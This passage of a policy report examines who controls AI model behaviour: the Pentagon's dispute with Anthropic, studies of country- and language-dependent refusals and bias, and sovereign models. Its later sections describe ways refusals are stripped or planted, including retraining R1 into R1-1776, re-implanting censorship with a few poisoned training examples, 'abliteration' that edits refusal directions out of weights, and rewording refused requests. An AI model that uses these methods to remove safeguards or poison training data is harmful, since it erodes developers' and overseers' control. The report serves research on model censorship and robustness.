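The American government has itself objected to depending on a developer's rules. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government rejected any restrictions. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

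The two limits were restrictions on use, which a company can put in a contract. A developer can also train a model to refuse, so the limit applies even if the customer ignores the contract. The dispute was therefore about whether the supplier or the customer has final authority over the model's specification. The same question applies to OpenAI's red-line principles, which customers also cannot override.

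The government's case starts from the developer's ability to change what its model will do by training and updating it. The customer can't inspect the model well enough to rule out an unwelcome refusal, and if the developer disagrees with the customer about permissible uses, the model might fail in the middle of an operation. Two of the three appeals judges raised these points at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," said Judge Gregory Katsas. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

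The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to the summary of Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026), balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Katsas found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the supply-chain law or the Constitution.

A California court had reached the opposite conclusion in August. The two rulings can coexist because the government relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its brief to the appeals court.

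| | Appeals court in Washington | District court in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) | A separate defense statute (10 U.S.C. 3252) |
| Ruling | Lawful | Unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| View of the government's case | The secretary was entitled to weigh the risk | "The record is slim" |
| Position in mid-November 2026 | The ruling stands; Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case | The ruling does not remove the designation that the appeals court upheld |

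The California case also concerned much broader measures. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government had told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and had banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

The government's argument has some force, because an army has good reason to avoid equipment that might refuse an order, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. But every developer that keeps its weights private supplies a model that the buyer can't inspect and the developer can update. Anthropic differed by stating its limits openly, which makes a model easier to plan around. The disagreement justified buying from another supplier, but it is much harder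 to see why it justified a blacklist. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

The government's conduct since then doesn't suggest that it greatly fears Anthropic's influence. Chatham House cites reports that the company's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. In an Axios interview published three weeks before the appeals ruling (*Lutnick*, 2026), the commerce secretary said the company was "back on the right side".

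### Could a foreign buyer make the same argument?

A French defense minister could repeat the Pentagon's argument almost word for word. France can't fully inspect Claude or GPT, the developers can change them, and the developers have published limits that French officials didn't write. France's argument is stronger, because the Pentagon was worried about a company that is subject to American courts and regulators and whose models American officials test before release. France has much less power over the company. It also has to consider that the company's own government may order a change, and since June 12 it has been able to cite an example of this.

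The American ruling doesn't bind anyone in France, and it rests heavily on how much discretion American law gives the secretary. But its reasoning can be applied in France too. If Anthropic's influence over Claude is a security risk to the United States, then every American developer's influence over its models is a security risk to France.

Foreign buyers have more trouble acting on this argument. After breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon could choose among several other American suppliers. A host government that excludes American developers may have to choose between Chinese models, to which the same argument applies, and a weaker domestic one. Open-weight models avoid only part of the problem, since they retain whatever the developer trained into them. The argument also matters much more for a targeting system than for a school tutor, whose occasional refusal delays a pupil by a few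 minutes.

Foreign governments may also face tighter limits on their use of a model than the American government does. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of June 5 told American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. A developer that wanted to keep selling in both markets could then drop its limits for the American government while still enforcing them for a foreign one, such as France's.

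### Writing other countries' sovereignty into the specification

A home government might try to reassure other countries by building limits on its own conduct into the models. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a future in which very powerful AI might let the United States threaten the survival of rival states, and fear of this could lead a rival to attack first. To reduce that fear, they propose, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models, in line with promises the United States has already made in the UN Charter.

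In the modest version, the rule signals that the United States intends to keep respecting sovereignty, and the signal is stronger if the rule is hard to remove. The ambitious version would guarantee that every American AI system refuses to help destroy another state's independence. For example, a model would refuse an American officer of any rank who asked it to plan the collapse of a foreign government through cyberattacks.

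A rule requiring respect for sovereignty would not solve most of the problems a host country has with a licensed model. Lutnick didn't need Fable's cooperation to cut off foreigners, so no rule in its specification could have stopped him. The rule also wouldn't determine how a model should describe Kashmir, since India and Pakistan would each say that it supports their own position. But it might provide some assurance that the model won't help its home government overthrow the host government.

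A foreign state would have several reasons to doubt even that, and Patell and Guest discuss most of them. Training doesn't reliably make a model refuse, as jailbreaks show. Foreign testers could try dangerous requests on the public version, but they would also have to establish that no secret version existed, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. And anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away, so a model might stop refusing within weeks of passing inspection.

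The other doubts are about the government. An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to promise restraint, because both want to avoid an attack while they are still building the technology. A state that had gained overwhelming power might consider the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise trivial. Even if a president is sincere, a successor may want something else. Patell and Guest don't expect the rule to be enough on its own, and would combine it with diplomacy and changes to American institutions. They also point out that rivals who are unsure whether the United States will ever have such power may need only modest reassurance.

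The Pentagon dispute makes the proposal harder to believe. A model that refuses an American officer's request on behalf of another country's sovereignty would restrict how the government uses it. The government refused to accept such restrictions from Anthropic and has told its agencies not to accept them from anyone. Foreign officials could reasonably expect the rule to appear in models for the public but not in models for the military. Anthropic's constitution already covers only its general-access models. An act of Congress requiring the Pentagon to buy models with the rule would be far more convincing than a company's document, because the government would have bound itself and could free itself only by a public vote.

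## How model behavior differs between countries today

Governments can change a foreign model through laws, contracts and pressure on its developer. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how much models' answers differ from one country to the next. They have found large differences, but most of these could have arisen without a government request.

### Four differences that are easy to confuse

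A headline saying that AI answers the Kashmir question differently in different countries could refer to any of four comparisons.

| What varies | An example | What could cause a difference besides a national rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's country | A student asks an American model and a Chinese model about Kashmir | Training data, engineering, the company's own views, the customers it wants |
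| The country the question is about | The student asks one model about Kashmir and then about Catalonia | Real differences between the places, or caution about the user's safety |
| The language | The student asks one model in Hindi and then in Urdu | Different texts in the two languages |
| The user's location | Two students ask the same product the same question in English, one from Delhi and one from Lahore | Local search results, stored memories, chance |

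Comparing locations is the only direct test of localization. If the weights, question and language are the same in Delhi and Lahore but the answers consistently differ, something in the product depends on the user's location. A rule for one country in ChatGPT would have to depend on location too, whether OpenAI applied it through a system message or a filter. The other three comparisons can make a national rule look likely, but a researcher has to rule out the ordinary explanations before concluding that one exists.

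Comparing a model's answers across countries can also miss a national rule. If a developer has trained its home country's restrictions into the weights, the model will answer the same way in Beijing and Brasília. Matching answers would suggest that nobody has localized the product, but they wouldn't show whose rules it follows everywhere.

### Differences by the developer's country

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations with each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the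 time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some of the answers were wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the American models. Accuracy therefore separates the two groups much less clearly than refusals do. A false biography can also result simply from a lack of training data about the person.

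Pan and Xu checked whether something other than censorship could explain the refusals. If the Chinese-language training data were the main cause, asking in English should remove most of the gap between Chinese and American models. All the models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 less sensitive questions, so they weren't just prone to refusing in general. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

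That last fact is suggestive, but it concerns a single model with academic origins. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Censorship is still the most plausible explanation, because the refusals closely follow the subjects that China suppresses. But the researchers chose questions that are sensitive in China, so the study can't show whether American models have similar gaps on other subjects.

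A model can also favor one political side without refusing anything. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model rated how favorably its own description portrayed the person. The researchers tagged each person with the causes that person supported or opposed and compared the average ratings.

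Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favorably. Models from Arab countries rated such people lower and differed most from the rest. The main axis in the results runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounts for about 55% of the variation. The Emirati model Jais and the Saudi model Silma were at the far conservative end. G42, the company that built Jais, later worked with OpenAI on the Emirati government's ChatGPT. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

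However, models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favored people with progressive causes more than the other American models did, while xAI's Grok leaned toward national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Baidu's leaned toward central planning and Alibaba's toward sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Alibaba's model also seemed more internationally oriented, possibly, the researchers suggest, because the company wanted it to beat Western models on international leaderboards. Baidu and Alibaba answer to the same regulator, and no American law required Gemini and Grok to disagree. So companies make choices of their own within a country's rules, and a difference between an American and a Chinese model may come from the two companies as much as from the two states. (The researchers collected these answers in late 2024, and developers have since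 replaced most of the models.)

### Why a model may not vote like its home government

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, tested whether an American model shares American foreign policy by having four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. Each model read the text of a resolution and answered "support", "abstain" or "oppose". Chupilkin instructed the models to judge the content and not to assume that they represented any country.

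GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek only 37.8%. Chupilkin compared these votes with those of the Security Council's five permanent members in two ways. The simpler one scores opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, and then calculates, over the N resolutions on which both voted:

S = 1 − Σ(model's vote − country's vote)² / 4N

The score ranges from 0 for constant opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. If one side always abstains where the other supports, the score is 0.75. By this measure, the three American models have been closest to China in this century, largely because China also supports most resolutions.

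The other method estimates a position for every country and model on a single line. It assumes that a vote depends on β × θ plus random noise, where θ is the voter's position and β is how sharply the resolution divides the two ends of the line. A resolution that nearly everyone supports therefore has little effect on the estimates. Of the five countries, Russia is closest on this line to the three American models, France is closest to DeepSeek, and the United States is farthest from every model.

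This result doesn't show that GPT-5 is pro-Russian, because the test includes only resolutions that passed, and many of them endorse things that are hard to oppose in principle. For example, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. An American diplomat weighs the provisions on trade and technology transfer, while a model that isn't assigned a country votes yes based on the statement that hunger is an outrage. Chupilkin also used a single English prompt and took one answer per resolution, so different wording might change the results.

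DeepSeek can therefore refuse questions about Chinese dissidents and still differ from China when asked to vote on UN resolutions. A developer who has to satisfy the Chinese regulator needs the model to be careful about Tiananmen, but has much less reason to train it on China's position on rural poverty or an arms race in space. The tasks also differed, since Pan and Xu let models refuse, while Chupilkin accepted only three permitted words as answers. Both results are believable, and together they suggest that a home government's influence, where it exists, is concentrated on subjects the government cares about at home.

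### The same request about a different country

Comparisons between American and Chinese models also depend heavily on which models a researcher picks. In a September 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues tested ten models, first comparing how often they refused harmful political requests with how often they refused equally harmful non-political ones. GPT-5.5 refused 90% of the political requests and Gemini 3.5 Flash 21%, while the four Chinese models ranged from 79% to 97%. Chinese models seemed to treat political requests more strictly than non-political ones, by 18 percentage points more than the four American models did. But about 17 of the 70 ways to split these eight models into two groups of four would give a gap at least that large, and the gap disappeared when the researchers left out Gemini and GPT-4o.

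They therefore ran an experiment that compares each model with itself. In every request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and nonviolent, on one of 18 topics such as the minimum wage or voter identification. The researchers varied three features:

- The setting is China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.
- The citizen wants either to organize other people, for instance in a petition or a strike, or to write an opinion piece alone.
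- The citizen supports or opposes the government's policy.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 requests. Only the names of the cities and the government change between settings, so a request about Guangzhou and Wuhan becomes one about Lyon and Marseille, or about the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. The table shows the share of English-language requests that each group of models openly refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organizing others | Writing alone |
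|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

DeepSeek refused 90% of the requests set in China and 11% of those set in foreign democracies. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Requests set in invented places show that the models weren't simply reacting to place names.

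The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organizing people than on whether it supported or criticized the government. Averaged over the three settings, the models refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to write a critical opinion piece without organizing anyone. This resembles earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The resemblance is imperfect because the models still refused many of the critical opinion pieces. It also varies by company, since organizing raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 percentage points but didn't raise DeepSeek's.

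The models could usually distinguish the two kinds of request. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify each request rather than fulfill it, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labeled 95% of the solitary political writing as not mobilizing anyone. Doubao often refused to classify the requests, including 61 of the 72 times they concerned political organizing in China.

### Does the experiment reveal a Chinese rule?

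The pattern is roughly consistent with Chinese developers training their models to satisfy the regulator, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused it. They could randomize the city in a request but not the country a developer was based in, and Chinese and American models differ in training data and post-training as well as in the laws their developers obey. Developers may make their models refuse too much because the rules are vague and leniency is riskier than caution, but the refusals could also be a side effect of ordinary safety training or come from the texts the model learned from. The experiment shows that the setting changes the answer, but not at which stage of development this began.

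The American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, although Chinese law doesn't govern what OpenAI or Anthropic offers elsewhere. They may refuse because fulfilling the request could get the user arrested. If so, some of the Chinese models' refusals may have the same cause. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign democracies was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, so about 39 points are particular to the Chinese models. Every real foreign city in the experiment was in a democracy, so adding requests set in Hanoi or Minsk would help show whether the models refuse more for China specifically or for authoritarian countries in general.

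Rewording a refused request often got the model to help, and the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. The percentages in the table therefore describe what an ordinary user encounters on a first attempt.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, November 2025) seems to contradict these findings, partly because of how it phrases its conclusion. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and concluded that refusal distributions "do not differ across countries", meaning that a model which complies often for one country tends to comply often for the others. But they also report that the models refused most when the context was Chinese or Russian, and least when it was American or French.

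The studies' designs explain much of the rest. Yadav and colleagues started from prompts on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibetan independence, and had a language model write counterparts for other countries. A prompt about Tibet and its French counterpart differ in subject, wording and perhaps how alarming they sound, which can hide the effect of the country. Liu and colleagues changed only a few words in their prompts.

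The results also depend on which models were tested. Five of Yadav and colleagues' seven models were Western, and a sixth, DeepSeek's, was a retrained version of Meta's Llama. In Liu and colleagues' later experiment, the largest effects came from big Chinese services, while the two small open-weight models had a gap of only 15 points between China and foreign democracies. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of Yadav and colleagues' original prompts, which left little room for its refusals to differ by country. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on the narrow question of whether naming China changes the response to an otherwise identical request.

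### Help with breaking the law in two countries

A model might also treat countries differently because it knows some countries' laws better than others. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues used Chinese and American court judgments to create 5,747 requests for help with unlawful acts, including one based on a Chinese rice-smuggling case. They counted an answer as safe if it gave the user no help. The table shows results for six of the models they tested.

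| Model | Safe answers, Chinese cases | Safe answers, American cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, without reasoning | 71.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| Mistral 3.1 | 33.1% | 46.1% |

The developer's country does not reliably predict these differences. Alibaba's Qwen was much safer on Chinese cases than on American ones, but so was Google's Gemini, while DeepSeek was almost equally safe on both. The two sets of requests are also based on different crimes, so their results aren't directly comparable. If the American cases included more minor offenses, which the models generally helped with more often, that alone could produce a gap.

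The models seldom identified the law in question. GPT-4o identified the relevant kind of legal risk in 7% of its answers on Chinese cases and 15% on American ones. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs its models to comply with applicable laws, but a model can't adjust to a law it doesn't identify. A developer that wants ChatGPT to follow a particular country's statute will probably have to spell out the statute's requirements.

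### Differences by language

An American model may describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English, even though no Chinese regulator has approved or examined it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six linked studies to argue that this happens because models learn from a web that governments have already shaped.

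Waight and colleagues first examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of them in place.

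Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first half of a phrase distinctive of state media. The models supplied the second half 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included such text.

To test whether this material changes answers, the researchers further trained the open-weight model Llama 2 on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic country. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect, so the scripted text seems to have an influence beyond that of Chinese news in general.

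Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers, translated into a common language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. The tendency was no weaker in larger models. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o's answers and 88% for Claude Opus's.

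Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each with most of the world's speakers of one language. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the experiment with Llama may not resemble how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model. But the separate results support one another well enough to make the explanation convincing.

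If what a government publishes shapes how models answer in its language, that government can influence a foreign model without passing a law about AI or negotiating with anyone. No specification calls for this result. OpenAI's objectivity default applies in every language, so a model that describes Xi Jinping more favorably in Chinese than in other languages fails to meet the specification. Fixing this would mean correcting the model's behavior one language at a time, and small languages whose main publisher is a government might well be corrected last.

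Language can also change how a model withholds help. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' extra reluctance to help people organize was almost unchanged. But about 23% of their answers to political requests were now hedged or evasive without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. For example, a model might send the user to official channels and help with only part of the task, and the user might not notice that anything was missing. (If it gave no help at all, the researchers counted the answer as a refusal.)

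The gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies was 62 points in English and 18 in Chinese. Including evasive answers raises the Chinese figure to 32. The gap is still smaller in Chinese, but counting only open refusals understates the Chinese gap by almost half. These figures are provisional because two AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers and the researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

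### One product from several locations

Few researchers have directly tested whether a product responds differently when people in different countries ask it the same question in the same language. Buyl and colleagues sent all their queries from a server in Belgium and acknowledge that they didn't test for location. Liu and colleagues varied the place mentioned in the request but not where the request was sent from. The large differences they measured therefore don't show whether a developer has localized anything.

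*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) comes closest to comparing model behavior between countries. Before the European Parliament and US presidential elections, bots in five EU countries and several American locations sent the same queries at the same time. They collected 4,358 pages of search results but only 174 answers from two language models. The European bots used local languages, so a difference between Poland and Portugal could come from the language as easily as from the location. The American locations avoid that problem, but they are all under the same national government.

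A cheaper way to study differences between countries is to tell the model where the user is. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five models with a one-line system message naming one of 193 countries, followed by requests unrelated to location, such as a prompt for a short story. The models sometimes brought the country into their answers without being told to, so a difference between the answers users get in two countries may only mean that the product passes the user's location to the model. But this method can't show how a company treats users who are actually in a given country.

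A tester who found that a model behaved differently in Delhi and Lahore would still have to work out the source of the difference. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of seven American and Chinese models, notes that companies may add instructions or filters that outsiders using their interfaces cannot see. Its conclusions therefore apply to the services as people use them, not to the model weights alone.

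Differences caused by personalization can also be mistaken for national rules. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems and randomly assigned the user's political identity. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user's views, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. Testers in Warsaw and Lisbon could therefore get different answers without any Polish or Portuguese rule if they used their own accounts and the stored memories hinted at different politics. Fresh accounts would reduce this problem. On settled subjects such as climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same position, so the user's politics would be a less likely explanation for a difference between countries.

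The differences a study finds can also depend on which product it tests. Pan and Xu used developer interfaces. In manual tests of Chinese models, they noticed that censorship could also shut down a whole conversation or affect an account, which their main study didn't measure. OpenAI has promised to tell ChatGPT users when a law has changed an answer, but the promise doesn't cover its developer interface. A study that used the interface from fifty countries could therefore find no localization even if ChatGPT gave different answers in one of them.

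## National models and what they inherit from foreign ones

A government that can't get the behavior it wants from a foreign developer can sponsor its own model. It can then choose the specification itself, and no foreign government can order the model switched off, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. But training a frontier model from scratch can cost billions of dollars, so many national programs start with a model that an American or Chinese company has already trained. They then have to find out which of that company's choices remain in the model.

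### Three things called a sovereign model

A sovereign model is one that a country builds or adapts under national direction to reduce its dependence on foreign providers. People use the term loosely. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, reviewed policy reports, industry memos and interviews and found no accepted definition. They settled on models that mainly domestic institutions develop, with data chosen to reflect the country, and that their makers present as an alternative to the dominant English-centered ones. This says nothing about where the weights come from. It includes Thailand's Typhoon and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, both of which are retrained versions of Meta's Llama 3. (Russia's new law is stricter and reserves "sovereign" for models that are Russian throughout.)

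In practice the label covers three arrangements, which give a country very different amounts of control.

| What the country makes | Example | What remains foreign | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained from scratch | South Korea's national foundation model project | The chips, and probably much of the text the models learn from | Three teams remain; the first public services start on December 15 |
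| A retrained version of a foreign open-weight model | Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 | Apparently the weights of China's DeepSeek V3, as a starting point | Available since March 2026 |
| A domestic product that runs on a foreign company's model | German public administration, with models from France's Mistral | The model and its updates | France and Germany announced the partnership in November 2025 |

Switzerland's Apertus and the UAE's Falcon were also trained from scratch, meaning that training started with random weights. In the German case, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the German software company SAP supplies the infrastructure, the system runs in European data centers, and a board of European nationals oversees it. This arrangement protects Germany from an American export order, but a French company still trains the model.

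A buyer can't always tell which arrangement is on offer. Rakuten (2026) presented its model as Japan's largest high-performance one and a product of GENIAC, a program that the economy ministry promotes. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Rakuten said only that it had built on open-source work, but users who downloaded the model found DeepSeek V3 named in its configuration file, and the two models were the same size. Coinlive is a weak source, but anyone with the file can check the claim. Rakuten's good scores on Japanese benchmarks don't show whether the model still avoids the subjects that DeepSeek's models avoid.

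### The foreign encoder in South Korea's contest

Rakuten's model would probably have been disqualified from South Korea's national AI contest, since the Korean government disqualified a leading domestic company over a much smaller foreign component. The science ministry launched the contest in June 2025 and wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams entered. In the first round, in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. LG's research arm came first with 90.2. The AI unit of the games company NC would have been the only team eliminated on points, according to The Asia Business Daily, but the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's main search engine.

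Naver had used free image and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen without changing their weights. These encoders turn pictures and recordings into numbers that a language model can process. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry's rule allows open-source tools but requires a team to train the whole model from newly initialized weights, with its own architecture and data. Naver protested that it had its own encoder. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, points out in Naver's defense that the encoders are separate neural networks. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

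The rule seems too strict if its aim was to control what the model says. A Chinese encoder might conceivably fail to recognize a photograph of the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989, but it doesn't write the answers, and Alibaba couldn't alter or withdraw Naver's copy. The rule also doesn't keep foreign influence out, because a model trained from scratch still learns from web pages that other governments have shaped, and sometimes from text that foreign models have written. The rule makes more sense as industrial policy, since a team that borrows a part doesn't learn to make it.

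The two removals left the contest one team short, so the ministry announced it would recruit another. In August 2026, after the second round, it cut the start-up Motif, which had done well on global benchmarks. That left LG, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). SK Telecom's latest entry has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). The ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027.

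### What further training replaces

A country that retrains an open-weight model can replace the developer's specification with its own, improve the model's command of the national language, and add knowledge of local law. The retrained model keeps whatever it learned earlier unless the new training changes it. As Lu and colleagues note, most "open-source" models are only open-weight, so the country can't examine all the data and methods that produced them.

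A government would probably find some inherited behaviors easier to remove than others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares an early version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has only learned to predict text, with the version that Alibaba trained for conversation. The researchers adjusted the early version until its internal activity matched the other's on harmless prompts. The match extended to most subjects but not to politically sensitive Chinese ones. There was no such gap between two versions of Llama 2. Qwen's political restrictions therefore seem to come largely from post-training, which a national team can redo at modest cost.

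Factual framing (which account of an event the model treats as normal, and what it calls the event) is probably more deeply embedded. Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media suggests that models absorb much of it from web text in the first, most expensive stage of training. A team that starts with someone else's weights can't rerun that stage.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is part of the model itself but not permanent. A downloaded copy lacks the filters in DeepSeek's own app, but it still refuses some questions and repeats official positions until somebody retrains it.

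### Do the refusals survive?

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. Only 2.7% of R1's responses were outright refusals. The rest were stock answers favorable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to related models. DeepSeek had made six smaller ones by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. The American company Perplexity had retrained R1 itself on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776, which censored none of the researchers' prompts.

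The refusals and stock answers can be removed, but they come back easily. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers in the mix, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. When the researchers replaced the stock answers with a uniform refusal, ten were enough to reach 98.5%. Some of the censorship also spread to other Chinese topics. Scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a team that tested only those subjects would have missed the censorship. National programs often use a strong foreign model to write training examples, and a few dozen censored examples among thousands might be enough to have this effect, at least on a narrow subject.

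Removing the refusals didn't make R1-1776 accurate. When the researchers got the original R1 to answer as well and asked GPT-4.1 to compare the two models' answers, GPT-4.1 judged R1's more accurate about 58% of the time. AI judges can be wrong, but a second one, OpenAI's o3, preferred R1 by a larger margin. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

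### A model can stop refusing and keep the official account

The clearest evidence on framing comes from *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), which tests what remains after someone edits the refusals out of a model. To make this edit, which hobbyists call abliteration, someone finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights, without further training.

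Ko wrote or borrowed 22 pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan, and asked each model whether each statement was true. For every pair the score is

d = P(yes to the Taiwanese side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)

and the index is the average of d. It runs from −1, for a model that always sides with Beijing, to +1, for one that always sides with Taiwan. Subtracting is important because an edited model may just say yes more often. One edited model became more likely to call Taiwan a country and also more likely to call it part of the People's Republic. The table gives the index for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the 16 pairs about sovereignty. Taiwan writes Chinese in traditional characters and the mainland in simplified ones, and Ko converted the same sentences from one to the other.

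| Version of Qwen | Traditional characters | Simplified characters | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Refusals edited out | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Edited, with a four-sentence instruction | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

The original refused 23 of 27 requests about 1989, and the edited version refused none. But the edited version still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 0.77 in traditional characters, 0.98 in simplified and 0.80 in English. In some Chinese answers, it also used Beijing's term for the events of 1989, "political turmoil", without attribution.

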